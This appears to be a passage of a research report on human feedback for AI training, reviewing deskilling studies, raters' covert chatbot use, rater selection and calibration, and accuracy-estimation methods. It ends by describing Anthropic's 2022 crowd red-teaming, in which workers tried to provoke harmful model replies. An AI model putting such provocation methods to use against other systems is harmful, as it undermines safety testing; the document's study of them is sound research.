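AI may also not be the cause of the fall. Nobody randomised when the software arrived, so anything else that changed at about the same time could explain it. One big change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Rosenbluth suggests in the New York Times article *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* that busier doctors may have paid less attention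 to each patient. But the count leaves out the screening examinations that had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

The patients from the waiting lists may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall in detection persisted when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients.

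In the examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas 25.3% of the time, which is also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived, although this difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. If AI helped and the patients and workload had stayed the same, we would expect doctors to do at least as well with AI as they did before it arrived. The lower rate could mean that the new patients had fewer adenomas, or that doctors had begun to look less carefully with or without AI and the software made up for only part of the loss.

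Randomised trials of such software usually compare examinations with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues point out that these trials exaggerate the software's benefit if using AI makes doctors worse on the days they work without it. In the Polish centres, AI appeared to raise detection by 2.9 points (from 22.4% to 25.3%), but detection with AI was still 3.1 points lower than before the centres introduced it.

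Some of the decline may also be regression to the mean. Detection fell at all four centres, but it fell most, by 12.1 points, at the centre that started with the highest rate (39.7%). A very high rate over three months is often partly luck, so it would often drop even if skill stayed the same. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

The study prompted several letters to the journal. In one, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors with a reliable tool get less practice at spotting growths and turn their attention to other things, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had designed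 their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

### Norway and Japan

Later studies have not found the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

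| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes both a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate decline.

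The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once the AI is gone. This would fit a loss of effort better than a loss of skill, although people can also regain a skill through practice. Alternatively, AI may never have harmed the Polish doctors' performance.

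The inexperienced doctors' results are hard to interpret for another reason. On average, about 17 months passed between their examinations in the first phase and those in the last, and we might expect doctors at that stage to improve over that time. They may have already learned most of what they were going to learn, or AI may have slowed their learning. We can't tell which without a comparison group of similar doctors who trained without AI.

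*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a situation more like the Polish one, but for three years. A single Japanese centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers compared 4,712 matched examinations. Detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors whose detection rate was at least 25% at the start. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that developers of the software were on the research team. Pedersen and colleagues add that three years is long enough for ordinary learning to hide a loss of skill.

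*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a critical letter, points out that the Japanese doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in examinations without AI, where the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors by drawing their attention to tiny growths. This is an effect during examinations with AI, not a lasting loss of skill. But it shows that the total number of findings can hide a change in what people notice. If an assistant flags many small errors, raters could report as many errors as ever while missing more of the serious ones.

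### After ten minutes with a chatbot

Randomised trials avoid the problem of other changes happening at the same time, but the ones on this subject are short. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three experiments and analysed results from 1,060. Two experiments used fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, and the third used reading comprehension questions. Roughly half of the participants could ask GPT-5 for help in a sidebar. GPT-5 had the solutions in advance, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone.

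| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 307 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved alone, after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved alone, never had AI | 73% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The people who had used AI solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more problems, but in the second experiment this difference was small enough to be due to chance.

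The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to make sure everyone could do basic fractions. But people with AI could pass by copying its answers. After all exclusions, the AI group lost only six of its 191 members, while the other group lost 41 of 163, so the AI group kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to drop using a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved was 6 points, down from 16 in the first experiment.

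People don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so this isn't deskilling in the usual sense. Some of the gap probably comes from practice, because the people without AI had just worked through a series of similar problems themselves. The rest may come from differences in effort. Participants knew wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping a problem suggests they didn't want to try. But their pay didn't depend on correct answers either, and people who earn more for accurate work might persist longer. The final problems also came immediately after participants lost access to the AI, so we don't know whether the effect would last even an hour.

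How people used the AI seems to matter, although the evidence for this is weaker. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without AI. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI (77%). The few who had AI but said they didn't use it solved 89%. Because they had done the same work as the people without AI, they were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups had similar scores on the easy first test. The people who asked for answers may also have differed from the start.

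### Programmers learning a new library

New raters often have to learn something before they can judge it, such as a software library that a model has used in its code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI hinders this kind of learning. They gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could ask a GPT-4o assistant that could write complete solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

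The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, which raters of code also have to do. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned to do this by making more mistakes and having to fix them.

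This tests whether people acquire a skill, since the participants had no knowledge of Trio to lose. Most had programmed for years, and the participants without AI did better at every level of experience.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 members of the AI group by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
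| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the people who worked without AI. They put in more thought, and even those who let the assistant write the code took time to understand it. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. A curious programmer might ask more questions but would also have learned more even without AI. Testing whether the questions themselves help would require randomly assigning people to these ways of working.

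The four people who repeatedly asked the assistant to check their code learned the least and took the longest. A rater who asks an AI whether each answer is correct is doing something similar, so people who design tools for raters have reason to be careful about encouraging it.

### Medical students who learned with AI

AI can also help people learn. In *Tool and Tutor?*, a field experiment at a Chinese hospital, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 336 second-year medical students to judge from chest scans whether a lung nodule was cancer. All the students heard the same one-hour lecture and then watched a 25-minute recorded lesson about ten real cases. For half of the students, the scans in the recorded lesson included an AI system's annotations, such as the nodule's outline and the probability of cancer. Each student then judged 30 scans, half of them showing cancers, with or without the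 AI's help.

The percentages below follow from the paper's regression results.

| AI in the lesson | AI in the test | Correct diagnoses | Cancers recognised | Harmless nodules recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% | 78.8% | 56.8% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% | 74.7% | 67.4% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% | 70.6% | 80.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% | 83.2% | 79.5% |

The first two rows show what the students learned, because neither group had AI during the test. The students whose lesson included AI annotations answered correctly about three percentage points more often. This gain came entirely from raising fewer false alarms, and they recognised slightly fewer cancers. In a hospital, a missed cancer is usually the worse mistake, so it's debatable whether these students had become better at the job.

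Learning with the AI's annotations also made students more willing to follow its correct advice. Students who had AI in both the lesson and the test rejected correct advice 15.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those who had it only in the test. Both groups rejected about two-thirds of its wrong advice. The AI alone was still right on about 85% of the test cases, more often than any of the four groups.

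The conflict with Shen and Tamkin's result is smaller than it looks. In the Chinese experiment, a lecturer explained each annotation and the students had no work of their own to hand over to the AI, whereas Shen and Tamkin's programmers could get a finished solution without understanding it. Both results are compatible with AI helping people learn when it gives them something to think about and hindering them when it does the thinking for them, but neither experiment tested this directly. Both experiments also tested people soon after the lesson, not months later.

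### How much of this applies to raters?

None of these studies followed people who judge model outputs. The crowd workers at DeepMind got better at fact-checking with practice, which shows that rating can build skill, but DeepMind didn't design its study to measure how months of assistance affect unaided ability. To measure that, a study would have to randomly assign raters to work with or without an assistant and test both groups unaided before, during and after that work. Paying some of them extra for accuracy on the last test would help separate effort from skill, because a bonus can make people try harder but can't restore knowledge they have lost.

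Until somebody does this, the studies of doctors and programmers are the best guide, though they apply to some kinds of feedback work more than others. The Polish doctors were looking for something they might miss, and software pointed it out on some days but not others. A rater who checks long answers for errors is in a similar position if an assistant highlights suspicious passages in some of them. The comparison doesn't fit a rater who picks the funnier of two jokes, because there is little for an assistant to find.

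Domain experts may lose skill in their main jobs, which developers can't prevent by changing their own tools. A physician who grades answers for a few hours a week practises mostly in a hospital, and if AI weakens their judgement there, their feedback will suffer too, even if the developer never shows them any AI advice.

Developers can't count on experts to report the problem either. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth he doubted that the Polish doctors had noticed any change. The programmers may have been more aware of what they had missed, since those who had used AI reported learning less than the others. But they had just finished a single task, whereas people whose skills decline gradually over months have nothing obvious to compare themselves with.

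### Raters who secretly use chatbots

Some raters use AI even when they are supposed to work alone. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers in their study had used a language model to summarise research abstracts. They based the estimate on keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written summaries. The study was small, and summarising is a task people are likely to give a chatbot.

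Shen and Tamkin ran into the same problem when they piloted their experiment. In the first pilot, with 39 people, 35% of those who weren't allowed to use AI used it anyway. In the second, with 107 people, about 25% still did, despite an explicit warning. They used AI on the coding tasks and on the quiz meant to measure what they had learned. For the main study, Shen and Tamkin moved to another platform where they could record participants' screens. They saw nobody break the rule in the pilots there.

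These figures don't measure how many raters cheat on ordinary feedback work. The participants were writing code with an unfamiliar library, not judging answers, and the researchers recruited only people who had already tried AI coding assistants. The true share in the pilots may also have been higher, since Shen and Tamkin identified cheating from copied instructions and pasted code. This would have missed anyone who read an answer on their phone and typed it in, and a screen recording wouldn't reliably catch them either.

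AI use should be even harder to detect in ratings. A classifier can examine the hundreds of words in a summary, and logs can show that code was pasted, but a rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better submits only a click. The developer may notice that the rater copied the prompt or responded unusually quickly, but some raters who don't use AI are also fast, and a careful cheater can wait before responding.

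Raters who secretly use a chatbot can make feedback worse even if the chatbot is as accurate as they are. Suppose five raters each approve 30% of wrong answers and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote then approves 16% of wrong answers. If two of the five instead copy their verdicts from the same chatbot, which also approves 30% of wrong answers, those two always make the same mistakes and the majority approves 22%. The developer believes it has five independent judgements but has four, one of which counts twice. Like an official assistant, the chatbot may also share the blind spots of the model that wrote the answers.

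Secret AI use also undermines attempts to measure deskilling. If a quarter of the raters in an unassisted group secretly use AI, the group's accuracy no longer measures how well people do alone. If Shen and Tamkin had not noticed the cheating, they would partly have been comparing AI users with other AI users, and might have concluded that AI does little harm to learning.

### Will there be enough experts later?

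In the longer term, AI could leave too few people with the knowledge to give expert feedback. Professionals usually learn by doing simple work first. If AI does that work, juniors get less practice or employers hire fewer of them, and in ten or twenty years fewer senior people can tell a good legal brief or diagnosis from a bad one. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston hospital, told Rosenbluth that people increasingly call this failure to learn "never-skilling".

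The evidence is strongest that juniors can learn less when AI does their work, which Shen and Tamkin's experiment shows directly. But the experiment covered about an hour with one library, Trio, and the programmers could have learned it later, when they needed it. An experiment by He and colleagues shows that AI can also improve training. Neither study provides evidence about how many juniors employers will hire or how many will become experts.

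Scientific American describes a 2018 study with a much longer time span, by Tapani Rinta-Kahila of the Hanken School of Economics and colleagues. A group of accountants had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is good evidence that professionals can lose skills they don't use, but it comes from a single group and doesn't cover people who never had the skills. Rinta-Kahila predicts that future programmers, accountants and lawyers may not understand the foundations of their work. The same article cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI, but the survey didn't measure whether they had lost any.

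Direct evidence will come late. The Polish doctors had almost 28 years of experience on average, so a shortage of doctors like them could take decades to appear. AI developers also need far fewer experts than hospitals and law firms do. Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 across all its fields, and a profession could shrink a lot before it ran out of people willing to grade answers for $100 an hour or more. A decline in the average professional's ability to work without AI might therefore affect feedback sooner than a shortage of professionals would.

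Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Wachter gives the example of doctors, many of whom would now struggle to examine a patient's heart and lungs without a stethoscope. But the skill of finding errors in an AI system's work does matter, because people need it precisely when the system fails. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, asked Rosenbluth, "If I lose the skills, how am I going to spot the errors?" Some medical schools have considered banning AI in the first years of training for this reason. A complete ban would make students practise unaided, but it would also rule out lessons like the one that helped He and colleagues' students.

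## How can raters be selected, trained and tested?

Developers decide whom to accept as raters, how to train them and when to retest them. The order in which they do this work matters. A developer who writes the entrance test before deciding what raters will judge may select people for the wrong ability. If raters discuss cases before scoring them alone, the developer can't see where they would have disagreed.

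### Define the judgement first

A "good" legal answer might be one that states the law correctly, covers every important point, or is clear to a client. Judging the first two requires a lawyer, but judging the third may not.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters built language models for legal, tax and news work. For one test of legal work, they divided each reference answer into required information, which an answer must contain to be complete, and helpful information, which it can leave out without penalty. An AI rater then checked how many of the required points an answer covered and, separately, how many of its claims the reference answer supported. Instructions for human raters could use the same division. Raters who know that an answer must give the filing deadline but can omit the history of the statute have to rely less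 on personal preference.

The definition also determines who is qualified. Chen and colleagues advise matching experts to tasks by sub-specialty, since an experienced cardiologist may know little about oncology. This is sensible, but there is little evidence for it, and the analysis of HealthBench found no clear benefit.

### Test for that judgement

Some projects test people who already have strong credentials. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of AI raters for translation, hired professional translators who were native Russian speakers with excellent English. They still had to pass a test and then an interview. In the test, they corrected translations, using the context and checking facts in the source. A second group of in-house raters received the same training materials but only had to pass an English test.

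A test can also measure the wrong thing. *MENLO* (2025) collected ratings of how natural models' answers sounded in 47 languages. Its raters took practice tests on criteria such as tone and fluency, and anyone who scored below 80% had to retrain. The researchers wrote the gold labels, and the examples were in English. Passing therefore showed that a rater understood the criteria, but not that they could spot an unnatural phrase in the language they would be rating. Checking that would require another test, with gold labels from someone who speaks the language well.

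High scores on very short tests are partly luck, so they exaggerate how good the top scorers are. For each language in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 15 people who described themselves as highly proficient judged how certain 15 model outputs sounded, and the researchers kept the six whose answers best matched the researchers' own. If all 15 people were equally good and right 70% of the time, the best six would still average about 80% on such a test, then fall back to 70% in later work. A short trial is still a reasonable way to remove people who are guessing.

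### Trial the guidelines and calibrate the raters

Chen and colleagues also set out a workflow for getting consistent labels from experts. Once the developer has found suitable people, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Check the draft guidelines for common flaws before any expert uses them.
2. Choose a small calibration batch with varied and borderline cases.
3. Have each expert label the batch alone.
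4. Let the experts discuss their differences, then update the guidelines.
5. Have the experts label the full set.
6. Measure agreement and send only the disputed items back for discussion.
7. If two experts still can't agree, ask a neutral expert to decide.

The first step exists because guidelines are often flawed. Chen and colleagues cite research by Ruan and colleagues, who found at least one recurring flaw in 77% of the human evaluation guidelines they examined from major language technology conferences. The flaws included ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales, missing edge cases and unwarranted assumptions about what raters already know. A language model can look for these cheaply, though Chen and colleagues want a person to check for bias and ethical problems. A trial is still necessary because neither the model nor the person is likely to foresee every disagreement between experts.

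The calibration batch should be harder than ordinary work. If 95% of items are easy, a random batch of 20 will contain about one difficult case, and the experts may start work without discovering that they interpret a criterion differently.

Experts label the batch alone first because a confident colleague could otherwise settle a question before the others have thought about it. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) used this order with three contractors rating recordings of voice assistants. Each first scored the same five sessions on eight qualities. They then met with a moderator, discussed their disagreements and agreed how to read the ambiguous parts of the rubric. After that, they scored 209 sessions in random order, without ever seeing the AI raters' scores.

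After that meeting, however, nobody changed the rubric's descriptions of each score, and the notes on interpretation stayed informal. This is fine for the three people who attended, but anyone who joins later gets only the text that confused the first three. For this reason, the workflow at Thomson Reuters has the developer update the guidelines.

Chen and colleagues say, based on their experience rather than a controlled comparison, that skipping calibration is the most common cause of low agreement. They use the labels that experts agree on after discussion, rather than a majority vote, as the reference answers. When experts disagree about values, as the three psychiatrists did, the neutral expert who settles the dispute is choosing a policy for the model, and the developer should record it as a policy.

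Thomson Reuters' experts also improved the tasks by raising problems with data collection plans and proposing new tasks for training. Some experts co-authored two of the resulting datasets. A developer who only asks experts to grade items would miss these contributions.

### What 50 gold items can show

Once raters are at work, gold labels are the most direct way to measure their accuracy. The result is less precise than it looks. Suppose a rater judges 50 gold-labelled items and gets 42 right, which is 84%. If $\hat{p}$ is the share correct, $n$ the number of items and $z = 1.96$, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) for the rater's true accuracy is

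$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here it runs from about 71% to 92%, so this test can't distinguish a fair rater (71% accuracy) from a very good one (92%).

A 50-item test is even less informative about how well a rater catches wrong answers, which matter most. If 25 of the items were wrong answers and the rater caught 20 of them, the interval for the share of errors this rater catches would run from 61% to 91%.

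A pass mark will still let through some weak raters and reject some good ones. If the developer requires 40 correct out of 50, a rater whose true accuracy is 75% passes 26% of the time, and one whose true accuracy is 85% fails 12% of the time. If raters who fail can retake the test once with new items, the weaker rater passes in about 45% of cases without having learned anything. Some of the improvement seen after retraining may therefore be luck.

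Narrowing the margin to three points either side of 84% takes about 570 gold items. If a rater judges 200 items a week and one in 20 has a gold label, reaching that number takes more than a year. Pooling raters' results gives an estimate for the whole group sooner, provided that raters get different gold items. If 30 raters all judge the same 50, the developer has 1,500 judgements but still doesn't know whether those 50 items were unusually easy.

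Some projects therefore also monitor how raters behave. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of models' feedback on fiction, raters first had to complete a tutorial and pass a quiz on three stories that experts had already annotated. After every batch, the researchers calculated each rater's agreement with others and time spent on each story, then manually graded the work of anyone whose results were unusual. They threw out the work of raters who failed these checks and had other people redo about 360 responses. It makes sense to use speed and disagreement only as reasons to look more closely, since a fast rater may be experienced and a dissenting one may be right.

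Removing raters also gives researchers a chance to improve their results, deliberately or not. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) guarded against this by having a separate team manage its 46 graders, each with a degree in the subject of the documents they graded. That team could exclude graders only for reasons unrelated to the measures under test, such as failing attention checks or rarely agreeing with others. It excluded one grader, and restoring that grader's 14 reviews changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%.

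### Why gold items go out of date

Measuring one rater precisely takes a year, which is long enough for the model to change several times. Gold items made from an old model's answers can hide a decline in raters' accuracy on the newer model's answers, as they would have in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Raters may also recognise repeated items or share the answers with one another.

A developer can keep a small set of old test items secret and add new ones whenever the model changes. If raters do as well as before on the old items but worse on the new ones, the model's errors have probably become harder to spot. If they do worse on both, the raters have probably changed, perhaps because they are tired or have misunderstood a new instruction.

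The new items need labels from people who can find the current model's errors, usually experts with plenty of time. When even they struggle, a developer can plant errors, as OpenAI's contractors did for CriticGPT.

### Estimating accuracy without gold labels

If several raters judge each item, a developer can estimate their accuracy without gold labels. The classic method, which Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, works because raters who are usually right tend to agree with one another more often than raters who guess.

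The method gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often they choose each label for each possible true label. When raters judge answers as right or wrong, the table has four entries, one of which is the rater's false positive rate.

Nobody knows these rates or the true labels at the start, so the method estimates each from the other:

1. Make a first guess at the truth from the votes. If three of five raters approve an answer, treat it as 60% likely to be correct.
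2. Use these guesses to estimate each rater's confusion matrix. That answer counts as 0.6 of a correct answer and 0.4 of a wrong one.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate how likely each answer is to be correct, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. If $p_k$ is the overall share of items whose true label is $k$, and $\pi^{(j)}_{k,l}$ is the probability that rater $j$ chooses label $l$ when the truth is $k$, then

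$$P(\text{truth is } k \mid \text{labels}) \propto p_k \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k,\,l_j}$$

where $l_j$ is the label that rater $j$ chose.

Suppose 60% of answers are correct. Anna approves 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, while Ben and Carl each approve 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Ben and Carl approve an answer that Anna rejects. The two products are

$$\text{correct: } 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.0216$$

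$$\text{wrong: } 0.4 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.0576$$

The answer is therefore about 73% likely to be wrong, although most of the raters approved it.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if raters' mistakes are independent, given whether the answer is correct. If two raters who are each right 80% of the time approve an answer, their approval multiplies the odds that it is correct by 16. If the second rater copied the first, or both secretly asked the same chatbot, it multiplies the odds by only 4.

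Blind spots that raters share are a worse problem. Suppose four of five raters believe answers with invented statistics, and the fifth looks the statistics up. The method starts from the votes, so it treats most of these answers as correct. The fifth rater then appears to make many mistakes and gets less weight in the next round. If such answers are common enough, the method can rank the most competent rater last. A developer can reduce this risk by including some gold items with persuasive errors and holding their true labels fixed during the calculation.

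### REALM

Dawid and Skene's method also needs several labels per item, which many developers don't buy. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) estimates raters' reliability while training the language model. One label per item can then be enough, because the model in effect takes the place of the other raters.

REALM assumes that each label is a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess. If there are $K$ possible labels, the probability that a rater with expertise $\beta$ chooses label $y$ is

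$$P(\text{label } y) = \beta\, m_y + (1-\beta)\cdot\frac{1}{K}$$

where $m_y$ is the probability that the model itself gives to that label, and $\beta$ lies between 0 (pure guessing) and 1. Training adjusts both the model and the $\beta$ values to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

Suppose there are three labels, and the model assigns a comment a very high probability of being toxic and only a 5% chance of being neutral. A rater labels it "neutral". The probability of that label is about 11% if the rater's $\beta$ is 0.8, and about 28% if it is 0.2. Because the lower value makes the label more probable, training lowers the rater's $\beta$, and the rater's later labels influence the model less.

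Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four datasets with labels from real people. The table shows how often a model with 250 million parameters was right after training on all the labels.

| Treatment of the labels | Personal attacks | Toxic comments | Film reviews | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every label counts equally | 84.6% | 70.8% | 88.2% | 61.3% |
| Majority vote | 84.9% | 66.6% | 86.7% | 61.6% |
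| Dawid-Skene | 91.6% | 69.9% | 88.6% | 60.6% |
| REALM | 93.5% | 73.1% | 89.3% | 61.5% |

With only one label per comment in the personal-attacks dataset, REALM reached 92.4%, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. REALM made no real difference on the emotions dataset, which was labeled by trained raters of similar quality.

These gains are probably larger than most developers would see, because Ghiasvand and colleagues used only the raters who agreed most with the gold labels and those who agreed least in each dataset. A developer who has already removed careless raters would gain less.

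Their largest gain, 50 points, came from an even less realistic simulation. Two of the three simulated raters were right 10% of the time on questions with two options. Ghiasvand and colleagues call such raters near-random, but random guessing would be right half the time. Because these raters usually chose the wrong option, ordinary training taught the model to choose it too. Dawid-Skene also did badly in simulations where two bad raters outnumbered a good one. REALM may have done better because it started from a pretrained model that could already answer some of the questions correctly.

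The $\beta$ values are better for ranking raters than for measuring how good they are. In the simulations with three raters, REALM always ordered them correctly, but on the two-option questions it gave a rater with 90% accuracy a $\beta$ of only 0.28. It also gives each rater a single value per task, so it can't show that a lawyer is excellent on contracts but poor on tax. The simulated raters made their mistakes on random questions, whereas persuasive wrong answers mislead many people on the same questions. A model trained on those labels could learn the error and then lower the $\beta$ of raters who disagree. REALM works only with a fixed set of labels, and the largest model tested had 780 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

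Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, apply a related idea to chatbot users who choose between two answers to their own question. The developer can't insert gold items because the users write the prompts, so Cai and Li take the two answers from a stronger and a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model 70% of the time and random clickers pick it 50% of the time, a user who picks it 55% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of a quarter. The estimate is rough without hundreds of choices per user. It is also too low for careful users with unusual needs, and too high for users who are persuaded by the stronger model's errors.

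### Teaching raters

Practice seems to have helped DeepMind's fact-checkers, and raters learn more from practice if they find out what they got wrong. *LabelAId* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives crowd workers this feedback while they work. A model uses knowledge of the subject and the worker's behaviour to estimate whether a label is correct, and the system steps in when the model infers a mistake. The system is meant to improve both the labels and the workers' expertise.

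These two aims need separate tests. Labels could improve because workers fix whatever the system flags, and the programmers who kept asking an AI to check their code learned very little. To find out whether workers have learned anything, researchers have to turn the feedback off and compare those workers with people who did the same amount of work without it. The feedback is also based on a model's guess, so workers can learn the model's mistakes.

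A developer with gold labels can give raters more reliable feedback by explaining the right answer after each mistake. The rater then knows the answer, so the developer can no longer test them on that item and needs separate sets of items for training and testing.

Clearer instructions may be the cheapest form of training, and they seem to have helped the students in Nakamura and colleagues' study. But neither feedback nor instructions will help much if a rater doesn't know the subject. A few corrected examples can teach someone what a developer means by "concise", but not how to tell whether a contract is enforceable.

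### Conditions that defeat competent raters

Raters who pass every test can still give poor feedback if their working conditions don't let them use what they know. The largest recent source on this is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025), which draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. The union, which is part of the Communications Workers of America, published it with TechEquity on 30 September 2025.

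In the survey, 87% of workers said they were regularly assigned tasks they lacked adequate training for. Many had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics and unpaid training time among workers' problems. Median pay was $15 an hour, compared with the average of $86 that Mercor says it pays.

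A union campaigning for better conditions has an interest in such findings, and 160 people can't represent the whole industry. The figures also reflect workers' opinions rather than the accuracy of their labels. But workers are well placed to know when they ran out of time, and developers publish little about it.

Each of these conditions can undo an earlier step in the programme. A test without a time limit doesn't predict how someone will do with three minutes per item. Raters who don't know how the developer evaluates them may try to guess what other raters will say, which raises agreement and makes methods such as Dawid-Skene less trustworthy. Raters who aren't paid for training have a reason to rush through it. Two-thirds of the workers surveyed spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when none were available. Workers in that position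 may be reluctant to turn down a task they don't understand.

### Google's rule on unfamiliar prompts

In December 2024, some of Google's raters lost the option to skip tasks outside their expertise. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes internal guidance, seen by TechCrunch, for contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic who rated answers from Google's Gemini models. The old guidelines told raters to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new ones read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

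One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the prompt to someone better qualified. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, since raters were to judge only what they understood. Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a new benchmark that checks whether answers are factually consistent with the material supplied.

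Google's reply is partly fair, since a rater with no medical training can see that an answer about blood pressure is badly organised, and the company may want to know. But ratings can affect a model even if they aren't used directly in its training, because developers use them to decide which version to release. The rule's effect depends mostly on what happened to the notes, which Google's reply did not cover. If Google left those raters' scores out of its accuracy figures, or sent the prompts on to specialists, the rule did little harm. If it averaged those scores with everyone else's, a clear and confident wrong answer could score well because the rater could judge only its clarity.

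The problem also predated the rule. OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked* quotes a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from six of Google's contract workers. They had assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise, sometimes with as little as three minutes per answer. The outsiders' results on GPQA suggest that more time alone might not have been enough.

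Rating forms work better if they have separate questions for accuracy and clarity and let raters answer "I can't judge this" to either one. The developer can then use a rater's feedback on clarity even when the rater can't judge accuracy, and learns which answers need a specialist. Raters will use that option honestly only if they don't lose pay or future work for it.

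## What must red-teamers know as models improve?

Someone who is good at provoking a model may not be able to tell how harmful its reply is. A rater who can't judge an answer about blood pressure can leave it to someone else, but red-teamers often choose their own subjects, so they can end up with a reply that nobody on the team can judge.

### Anthropic's crowd workers in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early effort at Anthropic that relied on the general public for both skills. The company had 324 American crowd workers talk to its models and try to make them say harmful things. The workers saw a list of example topics but no definition of harm. At each turn they picked the more harmful of two replies, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. They made 38,961 attempts and considered about 35% successful.

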